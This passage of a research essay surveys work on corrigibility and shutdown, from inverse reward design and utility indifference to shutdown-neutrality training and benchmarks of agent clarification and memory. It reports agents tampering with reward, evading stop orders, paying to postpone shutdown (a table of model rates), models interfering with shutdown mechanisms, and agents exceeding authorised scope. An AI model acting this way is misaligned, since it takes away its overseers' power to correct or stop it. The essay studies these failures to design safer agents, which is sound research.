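Preferences can also appear to change because the agent has moved to a situation that nobody had in mind when stating them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent treat the reward function its designer wrote down as evidence about what she wants, and only for the setting she wrote it for. They assume that:

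P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ e^(*k*V)

V is how well the resulting behaviour would score on the true reward in the training setting, and *k* measures the designer's skill. The agent reverses this with Bayes' rule to get a probability for each possible true reward.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She designs its reward function for a training map containing only grass, dirt and the target. The robot then encounters lava. On the training map, a reward function with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour as one with no penalty. Her reward function is therefore no evidence of whether she wants the robot to avoid lava, and the robot's belief about that stays at its prior. A robot that took the reward function literally might drive straight through the lava.

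Uncertainty about lava is not enough to make the robot avoid it, because a robot that maximised expected reward would average over the possible reward functions. The researchers instead had the robot sample plausible reward functions and plan for the worst of them at each step.

This robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that followed the stated reward literally, often even when its sensor readings did not identify lava as a separate type of terrain. Both robots did worse when software first classified every square as grass, dirt or target. The literal robot was then likely to encounter lava that the software had labelled as a target. The cautious robot had to infer the plausible reward functions from these labels, which was harder than inferring them from the raw readings.

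Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid things that might be good, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could use its uncertainty better by asking the designer follow-up questions, though the robot in their experiments had no way to ask. To estimate the possible gain with the earlier numbers, suppose a short cut over unfamiliar ground saves 1, and the robot's belief about the value of crossing that ground has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Avoiding the short cut is worth 0, taking it without asking is worth 1 on average, and asking a principal who errs 5% of the time is worth about 1.31.

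A robot that had stopped asking about grass and dirt would therefore start asking again when it reached the lava. It would then learn about lava too, and could stop asking after about five observations. New contexts can restore deference repeatedly, but only while the agent keeps meeting them and recognises them as new. The method also gives the robot no protection if its prior excludes everything close to the true reward function.

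Designers may want the agent to combine what it learns in different settings. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method in which a designer writes a separate reward function for each of several environments. The method treats these as independent evidence about a single true reward function and infers a distribution over what it might be. This makes the designer's job easier, but the agent plans with the average of the distribution, so its remaining uncertainty has no effect on what it does.

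### Contexts the agent cannot see

Sometimes preferences depend on something missing from the agent's data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. It could be the day of the week, the standard a person used to compare two options, or which of many people made the comparison.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If the assistant learns one score for each response from everybody's comparisons, it learns to leave the grant out. They prove that the standard method ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. This rule does not directly account for how much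 each person stands to gain or lose.

Their alternative estimates a range of possible scores for each option. The range reflects hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so it may not shrink to a single value even with unlimited comparisons. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot responses, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In models trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness comparisons, the information available to the model accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores, respectively. The figure was 53% in a model trained on both without labels to distinguish them, which indicated that relevant information was missing.

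A lasting range of scores seems to give an assistant a lasting reason to defer. In an invented example, reading about the grant is worth 10 to a low-income student and −1 to anyone else, and 20% of students have low incomes. Including the information without asking is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average. Asking a student who errs 5% of the time whether she wants it is worth 1.86, so Δ is 1.86 − 1.2 = 0.66. An assistant with a single score learned from the comparisons would have no reason to mention the grant.

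But the assistant may work out which kind of student it is helping. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) criticises methods that average over hidden context separately for each option, because the same person makes many comparisons and her earlier answers help predict her later ones. Suppose each earlier choice correctly indicates a student's income group 80% of the time. After three choices typical of richer students, the chance that she has a low income falls from 20% to about 0.4%. Asking is then worth −0.013 and leaving the grant out is worth 0, so the assistant stops asking. A method that ignored those choices would keep it asking, but by discarding evidence about her, as an inflated noise variance does.

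An agent can also learn how preferences vary with a context it can observe. In the original example of eroding deference, the agent stopped asking after five observations. If the principal had unrelated preferences for each day of the week, and the agent learned each day's preferences separately, it would need five observations per day, or 35 in total. It would then stop asking altogether, even though her preferences still changed every morning.

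## Deference that does not depend on uncertainty

Changing preferences and new contexts only delay the point at which an agent has nothing left to learn from its principal's answers. Some researchers have looked for a reason to accept correction that would still apply after that point. In their designs, an agent should let its principal stop it even when it knows exactly what she wants.

### Compensating the agent for shutdown

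Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010 and developed it in *Motivated Value Selection*. Others had suggested making an AI believe that nobody would press its off switch. Armstrong objected that "nobody will press the switch" is hard to define in basic terms, and that false beliefs could have unpredictable effects in a very capable system. He preferred to change what the agent values and leave its beliefs accurate.

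Suppose the shutdown signal passes through a random device that blocks it extremely rarely. The designers give each outcome in which the signal gets through the same value as the matching outcome in which the device blocks it. The coffee robot with a fixed goal scored 10 for delivering coffee and had a 10% chance of being switched off on the way. It now also scores 10 if it is switched off, because it would have delivered the coffee if the device had blocked the signal. Leaving the switch alone is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10, the same as disabling it, however sure the robot is about the value of coffee.

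The same method can cover a change of goal. When the agent's utility function changes from *u* to *v*, its total utility becomes:

*v* − E(*v* | the change happens) + E(*u* | the device blocks the change)

If the robot expects to score 10 on *u* by fetching coffee and 6 on *v* by fetching tea after reprogramming, its new total is *v* − 6 + 10. It expects 10 either way, so it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The −6 and +10 are constants, so after the change it just tries to fetch tea. Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues *u* alone before the change and *v* alone after it, provided the expected utilities are finite.

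Because the agent pursues only *u*, it doesn't plan for the change even when it knows the change is coming. Suppose the robot could bring coffee worth 6 now or better coffee worth 10 in an hour, and it knows that its principal will reprogram it in half an hour. It waits for the better coffee, so she gets no coffee at all. It would also burn all the tea in the house to make the present coffee slightly hotter. Armstrong accepts such behaviour as a consequence of indifference, though possibly an undesirable one.

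A small gain is enough to end an agent's indifference, as Carey's games showed, and Armstrong grants that an indifferent agent has no motive to protect the switch. He also reports objections from Soares and colleagues that the agent might not maintain the machinery that changes its values and might build subagents that lack it. He concludes that designers would have to combine indifference with more active safeguards.

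### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent a direct reason to defer. The paper begins with a result about ordinary agents that maximise the expected sum of a single reward. It considers environments with three features:

- Switching off gives a reward of 0 from then on.
- A tampering action fixes every later reward at more than twice the highest genuine one.
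- Some disasters carry a small positive reward, because the reward function fails to register the harm.

Such an agent refuses to switch off whenever it expects more than 0 reward from continuing. It tampers with its reward whenever it can, and will go through a disaster to reach a large enough reward. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' desiderata across this class of environments. The result doesn't rule out a reward function that satisfies all five in a particular environment.

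Nayebi's alternative scores the agent on five things, in descending order of weight:

1. Deference: 1 for waiting for the principal's decision, and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: 1 if everything it tells her is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals, which stands in for irreversible effects.
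5. The task: the ordinary payoff, which lies between −B and B.

The weights must be far enough apart that gains on lower-ranked terms can't make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. If B is 1 and the caution penalty is either 0 or its maximum of 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough. An agent that waits but does as badly as possible on everything else scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. An agent that acts alone and does as well as possible on everything else scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. The agent therefore waits even if it is certain that the action is worth 1 and that its principal often makes mistakes.

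Nayebi's main theorem is that in a one-round off-switch game, every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and minimizes side effects, and serves the task within those limits. This holds whatever the agent and the principal can each observe, so Garber and colleagues' result that a better-informed principal may get less deference does not apply. In their file-deletion game, an agent that always asks and truthfully reports which code it has would achieve a payoff of 2, compared with at most 1.75 without messages.

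But in the theorem's game, the agent chooses to ask, and the rules then ensure that a refusal stops it. The theorem therefore does not show that the agent would obey a refusal it could ignore. Milli and colleagues' robot, by contrast, could still act against an order after hearing it. The ranked agent also maximises a single number, the weighted sum of its five scores. The earlier impossibility result does not apply to it because that sum rewards deference directly and the one-round game contains no tampering action.

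Nayebi extends the design to many rounds and to scores that the agent has learned imperfectly. The chance of a violation then has an upper bound that grows with the errors in learning and planning. This bound holds only if the safety margins outweigh everything the agent could gain in later rounds. Nayebi calculates that larger weights can achieve this only if the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one round later, is below 1/3 at best. The true threshold is below 0.1, because the margin for caution must also outweigh a sum that includes the three larger weights. An agent that plans far ahead needs a discount factor close to 1, and for such agents Nayebi relies on capping the rewards.

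The many-round theorem also guarantees that people will be better off on average, but only under a condition that is almost impossible to meet. The worst expected task payoff without a safety violation must be at least B, which is the highest possible payoff. Even if the two are equal, the formula allows no error.

Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent that someone has tampered with will ever violate these rules, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. But checking for violations over a limited number of steps is feasible.

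### Leaving the agent without a preference about when it stops

An indifferent agent will disable its switch for any small gain, so Thornley looks for neutrality that persists despite small gains. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out the theorem that motivates him. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or press it. Under six assumptions, including that the agent has transitive preferences and doesn't care about touching the button in itself, it reliably prevents a press if it prefers what it expects without a press, and reliably causes a press if it prefers what it expects after one.

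Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers a report that scores 5 to one that scores 3 if it will be shut down at the same time in both cases. It has no preference between a short run that scores 5 and a long run that scores 9, and it would still have none if the short run scored 6. It chooses between the two lengths at random and then does its best within the length it has chosen.

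Thornley proves that this property, together with some other conditions, makes an agent neutral, meaning roughly that it never gives anything up to change the chances of an early or late shutdown. In one test question, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with work that would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with work that would score 9. It can write a script that raises the chance of the late shutdown to 75%, but the effort would lower the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected score would write it. A neutral agent would decline, even if it were certain what its principal wants, because its work would be worse whether shutdown came early or late.

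*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward function for training this behaviour. The agent faces the same situation repeatedly, and the more often it has chosen a run length, the less it earns for choosing that length again. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied the method to larger networks and to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Their early language-model results were partly due to the order of the answer options, so they reran those experiments and published an update on 7 October 2026.

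In the small grid worlds, agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. Agents with ordinary training always chose the same run length in a given grid. Agents with the new training varied their choice, scoring about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means an even split between two lengths. They also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for the agents with ordinary training. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that random choices kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

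Four language models learned from 2,048 written tasks in which they chose when to be shut down and how well to work. The researchers then gave them questions like the one about the script, which they had not seen in training. The figures show how often each model paid to postpone shutdown:

| Model | Ordinary training | Neutrality training | Ordinary training, small gain | Neutrality training, small gain |
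|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training moved every model in the intended direction, but on the main test all four still gave something up for a later shutdown in about two-thirds of cases or more, which a neutral agent would never do. Added randomness doesn't explain the whole effect of the training, because it could pull a rate towards 50% but not below it, and two models fell below 50% when the gain was small. The models also still changed the shutdown time in at least 95% of cases where doing so improved their work. But nobody in these questions asks the model to stop, so the results don't show whether it would obey such a request.

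*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that neutrality makes agents much less useful. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. A neutral agent chooses each equally often and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. The neutral agent still gets the maximum score on the researchers' measure of usefulness, because that measure compares each run only with others of the same length. *Towards shutdownable agents* acknowledges that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in that sense too, and he and his colleagues plan to test this.

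Neutrality doesn't guarantee that an agent's subagents will be safe either. A neutral agent would create subagents if doing so seemed worthwhile for every possible run length. Thornley's side replies that exact copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent wouldn't spend resources to hide what it was building, so people would probably notice.

### Making corrigibility the goal

An agent might also value compliance for its own sake. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a dog picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when his owner asks. He wants to eat it, but once she asks, he would rather drop it. An agent could similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. Thornley doubts that designers could easily train an aversion to tampering with shutdown buttons. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* replies that they would need to train this aversion separately only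 if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop.

The alignment researcher Max Harms takes this idea furthest in *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024). Nayebi's agent ranks its own task last, whereas Harms's agent has no task of its own. Its only goal is to keep its principal able to understand, direct and correct it, and it fetches coffee because she asks. Harms argues that any other final goal would give the agent a reason to resist her corrections. Learning her preferences perfectly would not weaken its deference, because satisfying them is not its final goal.

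Harms also hopes that an imperfectly corrigible agent would improve, because an agent that mostly wants to be correctable should help its principal find and repair the ways in which it isn't. This argument is informal, and it fails if the agent has learned a similar but wrong goal, such as getting its principal to press an approval button, because it would then have a reason to protect that goal. Harms sketched a formal measure of corrigibility but did not offer it as a finished definition that designers could train on.

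A much simpler goal for an agent is to be shut down. As *Towards shutdownable agents* recounts, Martin, Everitt and Hutter proposed in 2016 that an agent should want to be switched off and do useful work as a means to that end, and Goldstein and Robinson made a similar proposal in 2025. Such an agent would never resist being switched off, but it might threaten people to make them do it, behavior that Soares and colleagues' third desideratum rules out.

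### What Anthropic asks of Claude

In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and priorities it wants its Claude models to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development. This priority is not meant to depend on Claude doubting its own judgement, so it should hold even if Claude is confident in its reasoning.

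Anthropic's main reason for wanting Claude not to resist correction is that its training methods are imperfect. A model could end up with mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct this. The constitution acknowledges that Claude might be right, and that people might agree if they had the same evidence. But they don't have it, and Anthropic wants Claude to be an AI people can reasonably trust on the evidence they do have. Anthropic accepts that Claude will therefore sometimes not resist when resisting would have been good.

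This reasoning still depends on uncertainty, but on the principal's rather than the agent's. As in the earlier example with two goals, she may be less sure of the agent's goal than the agent is. The agent's confidence gives her no reason to let it refuse correction unless she can check that the confidence is justified.

Under the constitution, Claude may raise objections and decline to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work, escape, or resist shutdown and retraining. Anthropic uses these instructions and the reasons for them in training, so unlike Nayebi's ranking, they come with no proof about what the trained model will do.

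### When a confident agent is told to stop

Suppose an agent is certain that its action is worth 1, its principal tells it to stop, and it could evade her at a loss of 0.01. The designs give different answers:

| Design | What the agent does | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reward uncertainty | Evades her, because it takes her order for a mistake | Her order would have to change its estimate |
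| Utility indifference | Stops, because it scores 1 either way and evasion loses 0.01 | Evasion must not bring even a small gain |
| Ranked goals | Has already asked before acting, and stops | The scores must be accurate and a refusal must take effect |
| Neutrality about run length | Doesn't pay to keep running | Evasion must come at some loss, since neutrality allows either choice if it is free |
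| Corrigibility as the only goal | Stops, because it wants her to be able to stop it | The agent must have learned that goal and not a near miss |
| Anthropic's guidance | May object, but stops | Training must have produced the behaviour the text describes |

All of the alternatives to reward uncertainty keep the agent open to correction after it has learned its principal's preferences, as designers want, but they require designers to specify deference or corrigibility correctly. An agent that gives deference the wrong score, or whose goal is close to corrigibility but not the same, can be just as confident as one with a wrong model of its principal's preferences.

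### Obeying the wrong person

An agent that stops when told to, regardless of its beliefs, will also stop for a principal who is mistaken or malicious. If it follows her other orders as well, it may do serious harm. Nayebi gives an example in which an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. The agent asks permission, tells the truth, receives approval and takes the harmful action. It still meets every condition for corrigibility that applies in a single round.

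Nayebi replies that the agent does no harm on average if the overseer always refuses actions she expects to be worse than shutdown and shutdown has an average value of at least zero. This answers the objection only if the overseer is competent and well-meaning. With the ranked goals, the result depends almost entirely on her, because the agent's knowledge affects the decision only through what it tells her.

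Another reply distinguishes the power to stop an agent from the power to direct it. A malicious principal who can only stop an agent can deprive people of the good it would have done, but one who can direct it can use its abilities to do harm. Anthropic's guidance applies this distinction by letting Claude refuse a harmful task but not resist being switched off. If Claude's chain of command has been compromised, for example because someone has stolen the model, Claude should stop helping and become passive, but it still should not deceive anyone or resist shutdown.

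Stopping can do harm, as the example of the toddler in the autonomous car showed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* therefore requires compliance only in specified circumstances, and focuses on those where the agent's actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. Under this rule, the car would not have to obey the toddler. But if the agent itself has to judge whether a catastrophe is coming, an agent that is wrongly confident in its plan will conclude that the rule doesn't apply.

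Retraining also weakens the distinction between stopping and helping, because a thief could take an agent that refuses to help and retrain it until it does. Armstrong wanted his indifferent agent to accept only the changes its program recognises and to resist illegitimate ones. That would protect it from the thief if the program identified the right people, but if the program misidentified them, the agent would resist its rightful principal.

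## Whether the argument applies to language-model agents

The agent in the argument has a probability distribution over what its principal wants and uses it to choose its actions. Developers also train language-model agents, which write text and operate software for their principals, on human preferences. But this training gives the agents tendencies to respond in certain ways, which need not include an estimate of how sure they are about a principal's goal.

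### From comparisons to a single score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score *r*. *RewardUQ* (2026) sets out the standard assumption about how scores relate to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

This is the noisily rational principal of the off-switch game, with β set to 1, choosing between two responses. Training finds the scores that make people's choices most probable. The language model then responds to many prompts, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

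A reward model's score doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that people will be evenly split between them, whether it has learned from a thousand evenly divided comparisons of similar responses or from none. In the second case, an agent in an assistance game would be uncertain about its principal's preferences and might ask the principal.

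The deployed agent also doesn't usually consult the reward model, although some systems use it to choose among several drafts. The agent asks a question if training has rewarded questions in similar situations. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a confident guess to a clarifying question. The reward model then scores the guess about 0.41 higher, so training favours guessing, even if the principal's answer would have led to a much better result two messages later. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of RLHF, arguing that it discourages questions and hedging by rewarding single responses.

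### Reward models that represent uncertainty

Some researchers have added uncertainty estimates to the reward model. One method trains several scoring networks and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Another calculates a probability distribution over some of a single network's parameters. *RewardUQ* compares such methods by their accuracy and by how well their confidence matches how often they are right. According to its survey of earlier work, researchers have used the uncertainty to penalise or discard responses with uncertain scores during training, and to choose which comparisons to collect next. Collecting comparisons where uncertainty is high resembles asking the principal, but the developers do it before the agent interacts with her.

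Penalising doubtful responses turns the distribution back into one number. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a general formula for a cautious score:

effective reward = −τ log E[e^(−*r*/τ)]

Here E averages over the possible rewards, and a smaller τ means more caution. The result approaches the ordinary average as τ grows and the worst case as τ shrinks. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula reduces to μ − σ²/(2τ).

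Suppose eight of ten scoring networks give a response 1, and the other two give it −1. The average is 0.6, and with τ set to 1 the effective reward is about 0.18. Training would favour a bland alternative that all ten networks score at 0.3. An agent in the off-switch game with the same belief would do better to ask. If its principal never errs, asking is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, compared with 0.6 for acting at once. The penalty makes the language model avoid the doubtful response but gives it no reason to find out whether the principal wants that response.

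Other recent work focuses on training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that estimates a range of scores, and tests its predictions on the half of the responses it is most sure about. A survey, *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), lists methods that use the reward's variance as a penalty. Measuring uncertainty more accurately could make training more reliable, but these methods don't give the deployed agent a belief that it updates when its principal tells it to stop.

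### Whether anyone can install such a goal

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to give a modern AI system the uncertain goal that an assistance game requires. Developers train these systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to improve its score on some measure. Astral Codex Ten explains that it has no obvious place for an instruction to be uncertain about human values, because nobody knows how to write any concept into a network directly. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that should make staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise, which is easy to describe, but nobody knows how to make a trained network adopt this goal.

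Russell replied that this is true only of systems based purely on deep learning. Future systems might combine neural networks with parts that people program, either because that works better or because designers want to align them. He pointed to AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves.

Yudkowsky granted that people can train powerful systems that appear to pursue simple goals in artificial environments, as long as the conditions of use resemble those of training. But he said nobody knows whether such a system would keep its goal if the method were scaled up to general intelligence, including AIs that build other AIs, or how to direct it towards things in the outside world. Designers can reward a system for what a webcam shows, but that is different from making it want the paperclips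 in front of the webcam.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, likes assistance games as a framework but has given a similar reason for not working on them. He expects advanced AI to come from scaled-up deep learning, in which training searches for a program that scores well. An assistance game would then be safe only if the learned program were uncertain about what people want and narrowed that uncertainty by watching them. Training constrains only how the program behaves on the training inputs. Many programs would behave identically on those inputs, and only some of them would reason this way. Shah would be more interested in assistance games if general AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search.

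These objections count against the remedy, but they also limit the criticism of it. If a language model doesn't calculate the value of its principal's answer, it can't stop deferring because that value has fallen. It might still behave as if it calculated that value, since training could unintentionally produce a similar pattern.

### Solving an assistance game at scale

Laidlaw and colleagues built a system of the mixed kind that Russell described. Their assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid with ten block types, including air. Only the person can see the plan of the house. The two share a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

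PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, largely failed at this game. It had to learn both what the person wanted and how to help from the same noisy reward. Most of its early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. One variant rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting.

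AssistanceZero instead separates prediction from action. One part of its network predicts which block belongs at each position, and another predicts the person's next move. A search program then tries out sequences of moves, scoring each by its average reward over the predicted goals:

R̂ = Σ *p*(θ | history) R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ)

The design therefore includes an explicit distribution over goals. In tests with one simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best PPO assistant, and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

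Laidlaw and colleagues also compared it with assistants trained in ways that resemble the early stages of language-model training. One learned to predict human building actions, and another received further training on an expert assistant's moves. This table gives the results with a different simulated human:

| Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
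| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. The researchers did not compare it with full RLHF, which they found hard to apply to this game.

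The assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls a block too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. This shows that a correction can change the assistant's estimate, as the argument for deference requires. The example doesn't test what happens once the assistant is nearly sure what the person wants. The game has no off switch, and Laidlaw and colleagues do not report whether the assistant became less responsive to corrections as it learned the plan.

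The game's rewards suggest that it could. Suppose a person breaks a wrong block 95% of the time and a correct one 5% of the time. If the assistant was 99% sure that a block was correct before she broke it, it should still be about 84% sure afterward. Putting the block back is worth 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 on average, so the assistant should rebuild it. If it had been less than 95% sure at first, it should have accepted the correction. It should also accept the correction if she breaks the block a second time, provided that it treats her mistakes as independent.

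AssistanceZero shows that such an agent can be built, but only for an environment whose goals programmers can list block by block. Laidlaw and colleagues outline a version for language models as future work. Messages would be the moves, written task descriptions would be the possible goals, and one language model would play the human while another judged the result. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions because its reward would depend on the whole conversation. But Shah's objection would apply again if the assistant were an ordinary language model, because its training would not guarantee that it reasoned about goals as intended.

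### When language-model agents ask

Current models vary widely in how often they ask clarifying questions. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), the average score for asking them was 24%. Twelve older models scored below 10%, while the newest at the time, including GPT-5, scored between 62% and 81%. One earlier model scored 67%, but its score fell after almost any addition to the prompt, such as a word limit. A word limit gives the model no information about the answer to its question, so how often this model asked did not closely follow the value of information.

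Agents can also ask unnecessary questions. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify when an answer would make no difference. An agent should act if one action suits every preference its principal might have, and ask if each preference can be met but no single action suits them all. Models often identified when they should ask, but still intervened when they should have acted, even though the value of information was zero.

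Waiting for approval is different from asking for information. *DelegationBench* (2026) makes a model choose between acting, asking for permission, requesting missing information and refusing. An agent that knows exactly what its principal wants doesn't need to request information, but it may still lack her permission. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) ran 15,900 trials under instructions that told agents to involve a person only at risky points, such as destructive or costly actions. An agent that follows these instructions waits because they require it to, however confident it is.

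*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether agents ask for missing information. It tested seven agents on 130 incomplete requests on a simulated phone, giving them a record of 3,051 past events in the imaginary owner's life. For "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the record shows which restaurant she means, but only she knows the time and the number of guests. The best agent completed 92% of the required operations but fully succeeded on only 48% of the tasks. No agent asked for more than about 44% of the details that only the owner could supply.

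When agents were told to look for gaps and ask about them before starting, Claude Sonnet 5 asked for 85% of those details instead of 26%, and its success rate rose from 39% to 54%. But the share of its requests that were necessary fell from 60% to 43%. The agents also asked 2.3 times as often when the owner's preferred option was unavailable. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking but then decided to guess, and some of those guesses were wrong.

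### What remembered preferences do

Ning and colleagues also varied how much of the owner's history the agents could see. With more history, the agents asked fewer questions, and a larger share of their questions were necessary. A rational agent would also stop asking about facts it had learned. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) found a similar benefit with human participants, who needed fewer turns to get a satisfactory answer from an agent that remembered their preferences.

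But the agents did not get better at asking for what the history left out. As Qwen3.8-27B saw more of the history, the share it asked for of the details only the owner could supply fell from 34% to 21%. This decline has a different cause from the erosion that the argument predicts, though the two look similar. In the argument's model, learning a principal's lasting taste in trips doesn't reduce an agent's reason to ask about plans she hasn't mentioned. Qwen asked less often about the present occasion even though the history could not answer those questions. It seems to have treated knowing the owner well as knowing what she wanted this time.

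*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) found that even an irrelevant preference can lead a model to choose for the user without explaining the trade-off. The study changed one line in an assistant's memory and kept the question and all other facts the same. In the 20 of its 100 scenarios where the choice depends on the user's values, such as which kind of life insurance to buy, five models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 0% to 3% of answers with neutral memory, and in 3% to 38% with a note that the user prefers short, simple answers. The note contains no information about insurance, so the increase did not come from the models becoming surer of what the user wanted.

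An agent can also mistake its own suggestion for permission. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all future sales pitches. In one version the user agrees, and in another she ignores the proposal. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it only if she agreed, and otherwise ask. No combination of model and memory system got both versions right in more than 23% of cases. Adding the text of the proposals to one system's memory made its agent act on ignored proposals 53% of the time, up from 26%. Recording whether the user had accepted each proposal helped some models considerably.

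An agent with memory can also learn to ask more often, if it learns that its principal wants to be consulted. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated four users over 99 sessions each. The users had different wishes for work and private life about matters such as when the agent should act alone, and some wishes changed after a bad experience. Agents with memory systems that retrieve selected past entries did no better than agents with no memory. Keeping notes in files improved accuracy, but agents then applied a wish from one context in another. Even when the correct preference was available, agents had trouble departing from their default habits.

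Two other studies come closer to testing whether an agent accepts a correction to what it has learned. In *HabitusMem* (2026), one agent correctly answered only one of ten questions about withdrawn preferences and another only two, even though the memory marked those preferences as withdrawn. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports that an outdated preference can influence an answer even when the agent recognises the newer one. These agents had the new information and failed to apply it, which is a simpler fault than the one in the argument, where an agent overrules its principal because it concludes that she is mistaken.

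Resistance to shutdown doesn't show this mechanism at work either. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) recounts that researchers found some models interfering with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. That finding concerns how models pursue tasks, not what an agent does after learning its principal's preferences. The cases in 2026 in which agents exceeded their authorised scope don't by themselves show that learned preferences had eroded deference, because an agent can overstep its instructions without having learned anything about the person who gave them.

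### An experiment that would test the mechanism

None of these studies varies how well an agent knows the relevant preference and then measures whether it obeys a stop order it could ignore. They also don't vary how often the principal is wrong, although in the off-switch model this determines whether the agent defers.

A suitable experiment could use an agent that books trips. Its history would contain 0, 5 or 20 of the principal's reactions to similar trips, all equally favourable, with unrelated entries added to keep every history the same length. It would also show how often she had cancelled a trip and later regretted it: never, one time in 20 or one time in five. Researchers would record whether the agent asks before booking the next trip and, in separate runs, whether it stops if she tells it to after it has started, while the booking tool still works. A copy of the agent, outside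 the test, would estimate the chance that she wants the trip, to check that the history had made it more confident.

For the agent in the worked example of eroding deference, the model predicts that with no observations it would ask under all three error rates. After five or twenty, it would ask only the principal who had never been wrong. It should begin to ignore orders to stop at the same point, because asking is worthwhile only if a refusal would change what it does. Other explanations predict different patterns:

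| Cause of the behaviour | More evidence about this preference | More unrelated memories | A principal who errs more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the incentive to defer | Asks less, and obeys less if she errs | No change | Stops deferring sooner |
| Pursuit of an unfinished task | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Mistaking familiarity for knowledge | Asks less | Asks less | Little change |

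Researchers could test the third row by comparing histories with different numbers of unrelated entries. If obedience fell from 90% to 80%, they would need about 200 independent runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

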